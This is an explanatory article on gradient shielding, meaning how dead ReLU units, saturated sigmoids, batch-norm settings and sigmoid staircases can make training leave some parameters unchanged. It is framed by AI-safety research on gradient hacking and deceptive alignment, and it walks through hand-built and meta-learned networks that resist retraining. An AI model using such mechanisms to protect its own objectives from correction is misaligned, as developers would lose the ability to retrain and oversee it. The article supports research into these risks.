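# Gradient shielding through saturated or dead units in neural networks

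## What a gradient update is, and what it would mean to shield a parameter from one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs match what its developers want on a collection of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to how much a small change in that parameter would alter the network's error. Gradient shielding is the idea that this quantity could be zero, or close to it, for some parameters, so training would leave them unchanged.

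The idea comes from a debate in AI safety research about gradient hacking, a hypothetical case in which a network acts to steer how training changes it. But the mechanisms are ordinary, and most follow from one short formula.

### The network, the loss and the update

The simplest kind of network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, sums the products and adds a bias to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to z and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that a single linear layer cannot compute even the exclusive-or of two bits.

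Two nonlinear functions matter most for shielding. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. (The slope is undefined at exactly z = 0, where software by convention uses 0.) The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is s(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid's output, so it peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and shrinks toward 0 in both directions. At z = 10 the output is about 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.000045, which is still not zero. According to Dive into Deep Learning, this shrinking slope is a large part of why ReLU mostly replaced the sigmoid in hidden layers, the layers between input and output.

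Developers also need a score for how wrong the network is. The loss is that score: a single number that falls as the outputs approach their targets. For one example with target y and output ŷ, a common choice is half the squared difference, ½(ŷ − y)², and the loss on a training set is the average over its examples. Gradient descent then applies the same rule to every parameter:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

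Strictly, the gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes slightly, but people also use the word for a single entry in that list. The learning rate is a small positive number that the developer picks. If raising a weight would raise the loss, the update rule lowers the weight, and it takes a larger step when the loss changes more steeply. If the gradient is exactly zero, the rule leaves the weight unchanged.

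Backpropagation computes all of these rates together. The forward pass runs the network on an example and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and works back toward the input, multiplying by one local slope after another, following the chain rule. It takes about as much computation as a second forward pass. Estimating the rates by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million and one runs per training example for a network with a million weights, according to *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, in the online book Neural Networks and Deep Learning. The algorithm dates from the 1970s, but its importance became clear only when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The paper described how hidden units came to represent useful features of a task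 as the procedure repeatedly adjusted the weights. In practice, the update uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples.

### One weight, four factors

Take a single weight w that feeds one hidden unit. It multiplies an input x, the unit adds its bias b and applies its nonlinear function φ, and a readout weight v carries the result to the output. (Readout weights are the weights through which later parts of the network use a unit's output.) With the squared loss, the chain rule gives the gradient on one example as a product:

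∂L/∂w = (ŷ − y) × v × φ′(z) × x

That is the output error, times the readout weight, times the slope of the nonlinearity at the current pre-activation, times the weight's input.

For example, let x = 2, w = 0.5, b = −0.4 and v = 1.5, with a ReLU and no other units. Then z = 0.6 and the output is 0.9. If the target is 0.4, the error is 0.5 and the gradient for w is 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 × 2 = 1.5. A learning rate of 0.1 takes w from 0.5 to 0.35, and that change alone lowers the output to 0.45. If the bias is −1.4 instead, z is −0.4, so the ReLU returns 0 and its slope is 0. The output is now 0.4 below the target, but the gradient for w is −0.4 × 1.5 × 0 × 2 = 0, and w stays at 0.5 for as long as z stays negative.

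Because the factors multiply, one zero is enough to stop the update, and the different zeros correspond to different mechanisms:

- **Output error.** This is zero when the network already gives the right answer on the example.
- **Readout weight.** This is zero when nothing downstream uses the unit. A gate, meaning a number that multiplies another signal and so lets it through or shuts it off, has the same effect when it closes.
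- **Slope of the nonlinearity.** This is zero for a dead unit, a ReLU unit whose pre-activation is negative on every training input. A step function has zero slope everywhere except at its jumps, and a saturated unit, one working on a flat part of its nonlinearity, has a slope at or near zero.
- **The weight's input.** This is zero when whatever feeds the weight is silent. Weights inside a dormant circuit, a group of units that no training input activates but some other input would, can be in this position.

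A stop-gradient is an instruction that passes a value forward unchanged but treats its derivative as zero in the backward pass. The training software therefore puts a zero into the chain-rule product even where the true slope is nonzero.

In a deeper network, a weight can affect the loss along many routes. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* assigns a rate to each connection, multiplies the rates along each route and adds up the results over all routes. How well a zero factor shields the weight therefore depends on where it occurs. A flat nonlinearity directly after the weight blocks every route, since all of them run through that unit. A zero readout weight blocks only the routes that use it, so shielding the weights into a unit that feeds a thousand others would take a thousand zeros. Nothing downstream can compensate for a factor of exactly zero, but the book cautions that large enough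 weights and errors further downstream can compensate for the small slope of a saturated unit.

### When a parameter counts as shielded

A parameter can have a zero gradient without being shielded. Suppose the toy network's bias is back at −0.4, so that its output is 0.9, and the target is also 0.9. The error is zero, so the gradient is zero and w does not move. But raising w by 0.1 would still raise the output by 0.3, and changing the target to 0.4 would make the gradient 1.5 again. When training reaches a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero for every parameter, often because examples that would push a weight up balance examples that would push it down. Everything the network can do still depends on these parameters, so a definition that counted them all as shielded would be useless.

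A parameter is shielded if its update stays zero, or nearly so, on the training data *whatever the training target is*. The target enters the product only through the output error, so shielding depends on the other three factors, v × φ′(z) × x. Their product is the weight's local sensitivity, or how much the output changes on a given input when the weight changes slightly. Exact shielding under ordinary backpropagation requires this sensitivity to be zero on every training input.

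The same holds when the gradient is averaged over examples. If the sensitivities on the training examples are s₁, s₂ and so on, a developer could choose targets that make each example's output error equal to its sensitivity. The average gradient would then be the average of the squares of s₁, s₂ and so on, which is positive unless every sensitivity is zero. The argument fails only for something like a stop-gradient, because the computed gradient then no longer reflects the true sensitivity.

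Shielding a parameter also requires its update to stay zero as training continues. Changes to other parameters may open a closed gate or shift a unit's pre-activation off the flat part of its nonlinearity. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step regardless of the data, so it would change a parameter even when its gradient is zero.

Shielding differs from freezing, in which a developer tells the training software to leave certain parameters out of the update, so that they keep their values however large their gradients are. *Gradient Routing* (Turner, 2024) presents a related method for localizing what a network learns in regions that the developer specifies beforehand. In both cases a person decides where learning may happen. A shielded parameter is still included in the update, but the network's own computation makes its gradient zero.

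Slow learning is harder to separate from shielding because the two differ only in degree. A weight learns slowly when its input is close to zero or when the unit it feeds has saturated. At z = 10, a sigmoid's slope is about 5,500 times smaller than at z = 0, which may protect the weight as well as full shielding would in a short training run. Over enough steps the weight can still move, and if the updates move the unit toward the steep part of the curve, the gradient grows as it gets there. Partial shielding shrinks a parameter's gradient in this way without removing it. How well it protects the network's behaviour depends on the length of the run and on how far the parameter can drift before that behaviour changes.

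### Where the question came from

The safety question dates from 2019, when *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and several colleagues, dealt with networks that learn to run a search of their own in pursuit of some internal objective. In the case that worried them most, deceptive alignment, such a network performs well on the developers' objective only because doing badly would lead training to modify it. The paper argued that the internal objective might then lock in, because it would have little effect on the outputs and so training would change it little, apart from random drift and any pressure toward simpler or faster computation. A footnote suggested that the network might also "hack" its own gradient. Hubinger expanded on the footnote in a post the same year, *Gradient hacking*, with the example of a network that checks whether its objective still meets some criterion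 and fails badly if it does not. The difficulty is that a gradient reflects only very small changes, so a penalty that begins some distance from the parameter's current value adds nothing to the slope there. The update moves the parameter downhill wherever the slope is not zero, so a step leaves the parameter unchanged only if the gradient is zero.

Two years later a group on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research collective, tried to build an example by hand. A researcher who posts as leogao summarised the attempt in September 2021, in *Obstacles to gradient hacking*. The design had an honest subnetwork h, which worked on the developers' task, and a malicious subnetwork m, which was to learn a different task from the same data. Functions f and g turned each training input x into a question and an answer for m. If the inputs were scientific papers, f might extract the body and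 g the abstract, and m would learn to summarise. A second loss, L(m(f(x)), g(x)), measured how badly m was doing, and an enforcement mechanism used that loss to perturb h's output, so that training could repair the damage only by improving m. But gradient descent has easier repairs available. It can alter f and g until m's task is trivial, or it can disable the enforcement mechanism. The design therefore works only if f, g, L and the enforcement mechanism all escape updates, and leogao proposed four ways to protect a subnetwork:

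1. Use a structure that is hard-coded into the architecture in place of a learned subnetwork.
2. Put in some kind of stop-gradient, either one that the architecture or training process already contains or a learned substitute such as a staircase function or a trick with floating-point rounding.
3. Make another part of the network depend on the subnetwork's current form, so that training reverses any small change to it.
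4. Multiply the subnetwork's output by zero before anything else uses it.

Making another component depend on the subnetwork does not meet the definition of shielding, because the subnetwork's gradient is zero only while its current form happens to be the best one for that component, and a different target could change what is best. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* calls the arrangement pretty unstable. Stop-gradients work for f and g but not for L and the enforcement mechanism, which must resist updates while still passing gradients back to m so that m can learn. For those, leogao thought hard-coded structure was the best hope. An attention layer, which lets a value through according to how well a "query" matches a "key", comes close to what the design needs, with m's prediction as the query, g(x) as the key and h's output as the value. This would work only if the layer first scaled queries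 and keys to unit length, and leogao did not consider the trick reliable across architectures.

The group found neither a working example nor a proof that none exists, and in a follow-up, EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, leogao identified some confusions in the framing. Within a month of the first post, Pope (2021) described an early experiment in *Meta learning to gradient hack* that tried to produce resistance to training through meta-learning. Even Conjecture's sceptical *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* concedes that a gradient hacker would be easy to construct if gradient descent could not change its internal circuitry or its connections to the rest of the network. Of leogao's four proposals, multiplying by zero is by far the simplest way to protect a subnetwork in this way. However, the subnetwork then cannot affect anything else during training, because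 its output carries no information.

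## Dead ReLU units protect their weights and output nothing

Any ReLU network can already multiply a subnetwork's output by zero. A sufficiently negative bias makes a unit dead, meaning that it outputs zero on every training input. Gradient descent then does not change any of the unit's weights, and the unit contributes nothing to the rest of the network.

### One dead unit in numbers

Consider a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1. Its weights are 1 and −2 and its bias is −10, so its pre-activation is

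z = x₁ − 2x₂ − 10

The largest value z can take is −9, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the smallest is −12. Over that whole range the ReLU's output is 0, and so is its slope. Now suppose that the unit's readout weight is 3 and that, on the input (1, 0.5), the network's output is 100 above its target. Even with an error that large, the gradients are:

- first incoming weight: 100 × 3 × 0 × 1 = 0
- second incoming weight: 100 × 3 × 0 × 0.5 = 0
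- bias: 100 × 3 × 0 = 0
- readout weight: 100 × 0 = 0

In the first three products, the zero is the slope of the ReLU. The readout weight comes after the ReLU, so its gradient is the error times the unit's output, which is also 0. Changing the target changes only the 100, and every other input in the range gives the same zeros, so all four parameters meet the definition of shielded.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) proved a general version for the incoming weights in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*. They were studying loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on one task after another gradually gets worse at learning new ones. Their theorem implies that if a unit's slope is zero on every input it receives, its incoming parameters get zero gradient on any batch and stay fixed under gradient descent. One of their examples is a ReLU with a large negative bias. The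 theorem also covers units stuck at a nonzero value, so it does not extend to the readout weight. A dead ReLU protects its readout weight only because its output is zero.

Reactivating the unit would also take a large change in its parameters. With the other parameters fixed, the first weight could rise from 1 to 10, or the bias from −10 to −1, and z would still not be positive for any allowed input. The unit therefore sits on a plateau, a region of parameter values over which the network's output on the training inputs does not change, so its parameters can move somewhat without reactivating it. They often do move just after the unit dies, because many optimisers use momentum, which steps along a running average of recent gradients. At a common setting, where each step keeps 90% of the previous average, the parameters move a further nine times their last step in total.

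Whether a unit is dead depends on the data as well as the parameters. In *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020) worked with normally distributed inputs, which have no upper limit, so they counted a unit as dead if its chance of being active fell below a small threshold. The key quantity in their analysis is the bias divided by the length of the weight vector. For the unit above, this ratio is −10/√5, or about −4.5, so with standard normal inputs the unit would be active about four times in a million. Each time, it would pass on a signal and receive an ordinary gradient. The unit in the example is completely protected only because its inputs never exceed 1.

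### Which other weights a dead unit protects

Suppose x₁ is the output of an earlier hidden unit. Paths through the dead unit contribute zero to the gradients of that earlier unit's incoming weights. If the earlier unit feeds only dead units, its incoming weights are also shielded, as are any weights further back that can affect the output only through dead units. If the earlier unit also feeds a live unit, its incoming weights receive any gradient that comes back through the live unit.

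Training can change the earlier unit through the live route, which may move x₁ outside the range 0 to 1. If x₁ ever exceeds 10 while x₂ is 0, the dead unit becomes active again, even though its own weights and bias have not changed. Arnekvist and colleagues note that, under the ordinary loss gradient, a dead ReLU can recover only if the distribution of its inputs changes. Lasting protection from that gradient therefore needs either inputs with a fixed range, such as raw pixel values, or upstream weights that are also shielded. A penalty applied directly to the weights can still move a dead unit, as *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes.

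In practice, few dead units seem to recover. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) counted inactive units while training ResNet-18, an image classifier with 3,904 units by their count, on a standard set of small images. The number jumped early in training, and very few of the inactive units later showed signs of recovery. In their explanation, an active unit's weights keep changing, partly because the gradient varies slightly from batch to batch, and may eventually reach values that make the unit inactive. The weights then get no gradient, so variation between batches can't reactivate the unit.

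A single oversized update can kill a ReLU unit. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses a toy model that multiplies one parameter by the ReLU of another. If an update pushes the second parameter below zero, the output and both gradients become zero, so the error stops changing. The same overshoot does no lasting harm when the nonlinearity is smooth.

### A dead layer leaves only a constant

A single dead unit protects only a few weights. When every unit in a layer is dead, no gradient passes through that layer, so training cannot change any weight or bias in it or in the layers before it. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls the whole network dead in this case. A skip connection, which carries a signal around a layer, would still let gradients reach the earlier layers.

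Some parameters after the dead layer can still learn. The weights applied to its output get zero gradient because that output is zero, but the biases in the same layer as those weights need no input and continue to update. Later layers can adjust to the values those biases produce. But these values don't depend on the network's input, so the network's output is the same for every input, however the remaining parameters change.

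Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, proved that a ReLU network with such a layer ends up outputting the constant that minimises its loss, which is the mean of the targets for squared error and the median for absolute error. They had encountered the problem while training deep but very narrow networks. In one test, the target was |x|, which two ReLU units can represent exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with ten layers of two units each still collapsed to the target's mean, about 0.87 for the inputs used, in about 90% of runs, whichever of the standard initialisations and optimisers they used.

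The collapse was an unintended case of gradient shielding, since nearly all of the weights in those networks had stopped changing in response to the training data, although it looked like an ordinary failure to learn.

### Pope's meta-learned initialisation

In October 2021, Pope set out to find such resistance by optimisation. The aim was a set of starting weights with which a network would output the constant 1 and would keep doing so after training to output sin(x). Pope searched for these weights by meta-learning, which treats a whole training run as something to optimise. This is possible because each gradient step is a differentiable calculation, so the chain rule can run backward through all the steps of a training run to the weights it began with. Each cycle went as follows:

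1. Train the network on sin(x) for 70 to 120 steps, beginning from the current starting weights.
2. Measure how far the trained network's output is from 1.
3. Backpropagate that loss through the training run and adjust the starting weights to reduce it.

The loss in the outer loop also included the network's distance from 1 before any training on sin(x), so the starting weights had to do well both before and after that training. The network was small, with four layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. The inner training runs used batches of 1,024 inputs, a learning rate of 0.01 and an absolute-error loss. The outer loop used a learning rate of 0.1 and was very unstable, with losses that spiked into the hundreds of thousands before settling. Lowering the outer learning rate to about 0.01 helped in later experiments.

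An ordinary random initialisation learned quickly, and its output had begun to bend toward the sine curve by step 10. After 100,000 cycles of meta-learning, Pope had an initialisation whose output stayed flat throughout retraining. Only the height of the output changed, falling from about 1.68 to about 1 over 70 steps.

The drop came from the bias of the final layer, which nothing in the network could protect. With absolute error, the gradient for this bias is exactly 1 as long as the output is above every target, and the targets, sin(x), never exceed 1. Each step lowers the bias by the learning rate, 0.01, so 70 steps lower it by 0.7, from 1.68 to 0.98. The meta-learning had set the output too high at the start so that it would be about right at the end.

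### Finding the cause

Pope first suspected that the network was only learning slowly because its weights were so large. Some had grown to more than 100,000, and a learning rate suited to ordinary weights would take a very long time to change them. Evan Hubinger pointed out in a comment that 70 steps was not very many, and asked whether training would converge if it ran for longer. He also expected that regularisation, or tuning the settings of the inner training run, would break the protection.

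Pope then tried to retrain the network in several other ways. One attempt ran for 10,000 steps at 10,000 times the original learning rate. Another used Rprop, an optimiser whose updates depend on the sign of each gradient but not its size. A third added an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, and this brought the weights back to roughly their normal range. The network did not learn sin(x) in any of these attempts, and Pope concluded that the large weights were incidental.

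Gradients of exactly zero would explain all three failures. Multiplying zero by ten thousand still gives zero, and Rprop has no sign to use. The L2 penalty still shrinks weights that have zero gradient, but this doesn't necessarily make a negative pre-activation positive. If the gradients had only been small compared with the weights, at least one of these changes should have let the network start learning.

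Another commenter, Gwern, asked whether the network could learn any other function or was frozen. Leogao guessed in a separate comment that the ReLUs were shutting off and predicted that the trick would work only for constant functions. Pope checked the network's internal values and found that everything arriving at the last set of ReLUs was negative, whatever the network's input. The meta-learning had produced a dead layer that output only zeros, so the network's output came entirely from the final bias.

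### Killing a layer with batch normalisation

Leogao had also worked out by hand how to build such a network. Pope's network used batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's values across a batch so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then multiplies them by a learned scale, γ, and adds a learned shift, β. In leogao's construction it sits between each layer's weighted sum and its ReLU, so the pre-activation is

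z = γ × (normalised value) + β

Batch normalization normally makes dead units less likely, and Lu and colleagues found that it could prevent the collapse in their narrow networks. The normalized values have a mean of 0, so some must be positive unless they are all identical. With a shift of 0, the ReLU is therefore active on part of the batch. But a sufficiently negative shift can make it inactive on the whole batch. Leogao suggested a scale of 0.00001 and a shift of −0.01.

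For the unit to be active with those settings, some normalised value would have to exceed 1,000, which is impossible in a batch of 1,024. Suppose one value is d. The normalised values sum to zero, so the other 1,023 must sum to −d, and their squares are smallest in total when they share that sum equally, which gives d²/1,023. The squares of all 1,024 values add up to 1,024, because the standard deviation is 1. So d² + d²/1,023 can be at most 1,024, which means that d² is at most 1,023 and d is at most about 32. The largest possible pre-activation is therefore

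0.00001 × 32 − 0.01 ≈ −0.0097

Only a batch of more than a million inputs could contain a normalised value above the threshold of 1,000, so the unit is dead for any smaller batch, whatever the data and the weights before the normalisation. The gradients for γ and β also pass through the ReLU's zero slope, so the parameters that kill the unit are protected too. Because both are tiny, an L2 penalty gives them only small gradients, and if it shrinks them in proportion, the threshold stays at 1,000.

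The guarantee applies only during training. A trained network normalises with fixed statistics for the whole population of inputs instead of the current batch's statistics (*Batch Normalization*, 2015). An extreme input then does not affect the mean and standard deviation used to normalise it, so its normalised value is no longer bounded.

Pope attributed the experiment's result to ReLU saturation and "not changes to the batchnorm layers", so the meta-learning does not seem to have found leogao's version of the trick. But if batch normalisation came directly before the last ReLUs and its shift was still 0, their inputs could not all have been negative across a training batch. Pope did not say how to reconcile this, but perhaps the last ReLUs had no batch normalisation directly before them, or perhaps the shift had changed.

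### What the method can preserve

In both networks, a dead layer can keep the output constant but cannot hold it at the intended value. Pope's network output was close to 1 after 70 steps because the meta-learning had timed it that way, and the final bias would have kept falling with more training on sin(x). By the theorem of Lu and colleagues, it should settle at the median of the targets, which is 0 if the inputs are spread evenly on both sides of zero. Leogao likewise predicted that the hand-built network would converge to a constant output of 0. The earlier layers would keep all their original weights, but the behaviour that Pope set out to preserve would be lost.

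According to leogao, ReLU saturation is an easy case of gradient hacking to deal with. Gradients reach the weights behind a ReLU whenever it passes information through, so it protects those weights only when it outputs nothing. A network can therefore protect only the parts of itself that it is not using in training.

The choice applies to each input separately, which a small change to the running example makes clear. Raise the bias from −10 to −0.9. The pre-activation is now positive when x₁ − 2x₂ is more than 0.9, and if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that happens for one input in 400. On the input (1, 0), z is 0.1, and with a readout weight of 3 the unit adds 0.3 to the output. With an error of 100, the gradient for the first weight on that input is 100 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 300. On the other 399 inputs in 400 the unit adds nothing and gets no gradient. Averaged over the data, its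 updates are far smaller than those of a unit that is always active, but the unit is exposed on exactly the inputs where it does something. (Variants such as the leaky ReLU keep a small slope for negative values, so they never shut off completely.)

Dead units are also easy to find by running some training data through the network and listing the units that always output zero. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used this to shrink networks, with a method that encourages units to die during training and deletes them at regular intervals. On ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, it removed about 62% of the units, and accuracy fell from 75.0% to 71.5%. Deleting a unit that outputs zero on all the training data cannot change the training loss, so the drop in accuracy presumably comes from pushing so many units to die. Deleting a dead unit would, however, erase anything stored in its weights.

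A harder test would be to preserve a function that varies with its input. In the comments, Pope announced a test with the two functions swapped, so the network would start by modelling sin(x) and resist retraining to the constant 1. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov later asked for the results there and got no reply, and Pope does not appear to have published any.

Dead units alone could not have passed that test. A dead unit adds zero for every value of x, so the whole shape of the sine has to come from live units. The same is true in Lu's simpler example of |x|, where one unit produces the right side of the V and the other produces the left. Each receives gradients from the inputs on its own side, so training the network toward a constant would flatten the V by changing those two units, no matter how many dead units the network also had.

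## Saturated units and step functions can carry protected bits

A ReLU is flat only where it outputs zero, so a dead ReLU protects its weights only while its output is zero. A sigmoid has two nearly flat regions, one where it outputs almost 0 and one where it outputs almost 1. In a comment on Pope's experiment, leogao pointed out that a unit with separate flat regions could pass on one bit of information while its weights stayed protected. A sigmoid could do this by outputting almost 0 on some inputs and almost 1 on others, with a slope close to zero on all of them.

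### How flat a sigmoid gets

The sigmoid's output is a = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its derivative with respect to z is e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))², which is the product of a and e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). The second factor equals 1 − a, so the slope is a(1 − a).

| Pre-activation z | Output a | Slope a(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

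The slopes are the same at −5, −10 and −20, and the outputs are 1 minus those in the table. Once z is a few units from zero, each further unit divides the slope by about 2.7, so going from 10 to 20 makes it 22,000 times smaller. The slope never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, although a computer may round it to zero. A sigmoid therefore gives only partial shielding, but it can be very strong.

### Passing a constant and passing a bit

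A saturated unit does not necessarily carry any information. Suppose the dead unit from the earlier example has a sigmoid instead of a ReLU and its bias is raised to 12, so that z = x₁ − 2x₂ + 12. For inputs between 0 and 1, z stays between 10 and 13, and the output stays between 0.99995 and 1, so the rest of the network receives a nearly constant value. The incoming weights get almost no gradient, but training can still adjust the unit's readout weight, which now acts as a bias.

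To carry a bit, the unit has to saturate high on some training inputs and low on the rest, with none in between. Later layers can then use its output to distinguish the two groups. The output differs by almost 1 between the groups, but a small change to the unit's weights barely changes the output on any single input, so gradient descent gives those weights almost no gradient. With n such units, a network could sort its inputs into as many as 2ⁿ groups.

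### An AND gate

A single sigmoid unit can compute the logical AND of two bits. Give it two incoming weights of 20 and a bias of −30:

z = 20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30

The next table shows its output on all four inputs, and the gradients when the readout weight is 1 and the output error is 1. (A different error would multiply every gradient in the row by the same amount.)

| x₁, x₂ | z | Output | Gradient for first weight | Gradient for second weight | Gradient for bias | Gradient for readout weight |
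|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −30 | 0.0000000000001 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000000000001 | 0.0000000000001 |
| 0, 1 | −10 | 0.000045 | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 1, 0 | −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 1, 1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 |

The output depends on the input, and it would be quite different if the first weight were 0 instead of 20. But no gradient for the incoming weights or the bias exceeds 0.000045. Doubling all three parameters would change the pre-activations to −60, −20 and 20 and reduce the largest gradient to 0.000000002.

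Similar units can compute OR, with z = 20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10, and NOT, with z = 10 − 20x. Any function of a fixed number of bits can be built from AND, OR and NOT, so a large enough network of saturated sigmoids could compute it. Small inaccuracies do not build up from one gate to the next. If a gate receives 0.99995 instead of 1, its pre-activation changes by only 0.001, and its output is still very close to 0 or 1.

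Gates further from the output are better protected. A gradient that reaches the first gate through a second one is multiplied by the second gate's slope, the weight of 20 between the gates and the first gate's slope, which gives 0.000045 × 20 × 0.000045, or about 0.00000004. The large weight offsets some, but far from all, of the protection.

This protection depends on inputs that are close to 0 or 1. On the input (1, 0.5), z is exactly 0 and the slope is 0.25, the maximum for a sigmoid, so the gate is least protected there. If x₁ comes from an earlier unit that training can still change through other routes, it may drift into this middle range, just as an upstream change can reactivate a dead ReLU.

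### What stays exposed

The readout weight is not protected in this way, because its gradient is the output error times the gate's output. On the input (1, 1), this gradient is almost equal to the error. Suppose the network has no other parameters and is now trained toward a target of 0 on all four inputs, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the loss averaged over those inputs. Each step then multiplies the readout weight by about 0.975. After 100 steps it has fallen from 1 to 0.08, while the incoming weights and the bias have each moved by about 0.00002. The gate still computes AND, but its result now has little effect on the network's output.

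Training can also change how the network uses the bit. Suppose we add an output bias that starts at 0 and change the targets to the opposite of AND, which is 0 on (1, 1) and 1 everywhere else. A readout weight of −1 and an output bias of 1 solve this exactly, and gradient descent gets very close to them within a few hundred steps. The gate hardly changes, because the error disappears before its tiny gradients can add up to much.

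A harder case is a target that the gate's output cannot express, such as x₁ alone. With only this gate available, the readout weight and output bias fit the target best by producing 1 on (1, 1) and 1/3 on the other three inputs. The remaining error keeps pushing the gate slightly in the same direction. At the same learning rate, plain gradient descent would need roughly a million steps to bring the pre-activation on (1, 0) up from −10 to the steep part of the curve, though other optimisers can be much faster. A larger network would usually have other units that could fit the target long before then.

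So the gate's weights can survive while the behaviour they once produced disappears. The behaviour survives too only if the readout is also protected, or if training leaves it unchanged for some other reason. Unlike a dead unit, though, the AND gate affects the output on training inputs.

### Why a ReLU network cannot simply learn a sigmoid

Leogao doubted that the one-bit trick mattered much in practice, because modern networks seldom use activation functions like the sigmoid. Leogao added that a network could not make up for this by learning such a function, because the gradient could then change what it had learned. However, some architectures still use sigmoids as gates, and the softmax in an attention layer can also saturate.

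A step built from two ReLUs shows the problem:

ReLU(100x) − ReLU(100x − 1)

This function is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.01, and stays at 1 for larger x. It looks like a steep sigmoid with perfectly flat sides. The slope on those sides is exactly zero, so at first the function blocks gradients to whatever produced x.

But the upper side is flat only because two large numbers cancel. At x = 0.5 the first unit outputs 50 and the second outputs 49. If the first unit's weight rises from 100 to 100.01, the step's output rises by 0.005, a sensitivity of 0.5. The output is even more sensitive to the readout weights, at 50 and 49. Both units are active and get ordinary gradients, so a single update could easily tilt the step. On the lower side both units are off, so their weights are protected like those of any inactive ReLU.

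*Programmatic backdoors*, a post with code from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same point about the slopes of the two ReLUs. The ReLUs would work as a stop-gradient if the architecture fixed both slopes at the same large value. In an ordinary network, training can adjust each slope separately, and the derivative with respect to the first slope is not negligible. A sigmoid avoids this problem because its upper flat region comes from the shape of the function, not from two trainable weights staying equal.

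### Staircases carry more than one bit

Several steps in a row make a staircase, which can pass on a rough version of a number while blocking most gradients. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* considers a staircase as one of its learned stop-gradients, placed after f and g, the functions that prepare questions and answers for the malicious subnetwork. If the steps were small enough, the values of f and g would pass through almost unchanged, but the gradient flowing back would be close to zero.

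Ten sigmoids are enough for a staircase that rounds a number between 0 and 1 to the nearest tenth. Writing σ for the sigmoid:

s(x) = 0.1 × [σ(1000(x − 0.05)) + σ(1000(x − 0.15)) + … + σ(1000(x − 0.95))]

At x = 0.32, the first three sigmoids are almost 1 and the rest are almost 0, so the output is 0.3. The slope there is about 10⁻¹¹. The staircase has eleven levels, enough for about 3.5 bits. Each extra bit requires twice as many levels, and so about twice as many sigmoids if the staircase is built from a single layer. *Programmatic backdoors* used a staircase of 40 sigmoid units in a toy model, giving 41 levels, or a little over 5 bits.

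Between the flat steps are risers, where the staircase climbs from one level to the next. At x = 0.35, in the middle of a riser, the slope is 25. If x passed through unchanged, the slope would be 1 everywhere. So the upstream weights get almost no gradient from most values of x, but up to 25 times the normal gradient from the few that land on a riser.

Any smooth staircase that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 has an average slope of 1 over that range, however flat its steps. If the values of x are spread evenly over the range, the staircase therefore gives the same average slope as using x directly would, but concentrates it on fewer values of x.

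The protection therefore holds only if no training input lands on a riser. Steeper risers make this more likely in a small training set but cannot guarantee it. Suppose the 1,000 in the formula becomes 1,000,000, and any x within 0.00001 of a riser's middle counts as being on it. The risers then cover 0.02% of the range. A thousand uniformly random values have about an 82% chance of missing them all. Among a million values, about 200 would land on a riser, where the slope could be as high as 25,000. One such input could change the upstream weights more than thousands of ordinary ones. A staircase is much safer when x can take only a few separate values, because the risers can sit in the gaps between them.

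Leogao was not sure that a network could easily learn a staircase, or that it would remain stable once learned. One source of instability is that the height of each step in the formula, 0.1, is a readout weight. At x = 0.32 the first three sigmoids are on, so their readout weights get the full gradient from whatever uses the staircase. Training can then raise or lower the steps, or merge two levels, without changing the upstream weights. *Programmatic backdoors* also questions whether a network would learn a staircase in the first place, since it would need "a very large amount of control over its own activations" to create the pattern.

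*Obstacles to gradient hacking* also considers whether a mathematical condition could rule out staircases. Requiring continuity would exclude sudden jumps but still allow the Cantor function, which climbs continuously from 0 to 1 even though it is flat on a set of intervals whose lengths add up to the full length of its domain. Leogao suggested requiring continuity everywhere and a well-defined slope at all but a countable set of points. ReLU networks meet this condition, and a function that meets it cannot climb if its slope is zero wherever the slope is defined. This rules out perfect staircases, but the ten-sigmoid staircase also meets the condition, so a staircase whose risers happen to miss the training data is still possible.

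### A network that runs a program while it trains

In theory, a network could compute anything an efficient program can using weights that training does not change, like those in the AND gate and the staircase. In *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon used flat regions to build a network that carries out any efficient learning algorithm while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains it. SGD updates the weights from a few examples at a time, and in this construction it uses one.

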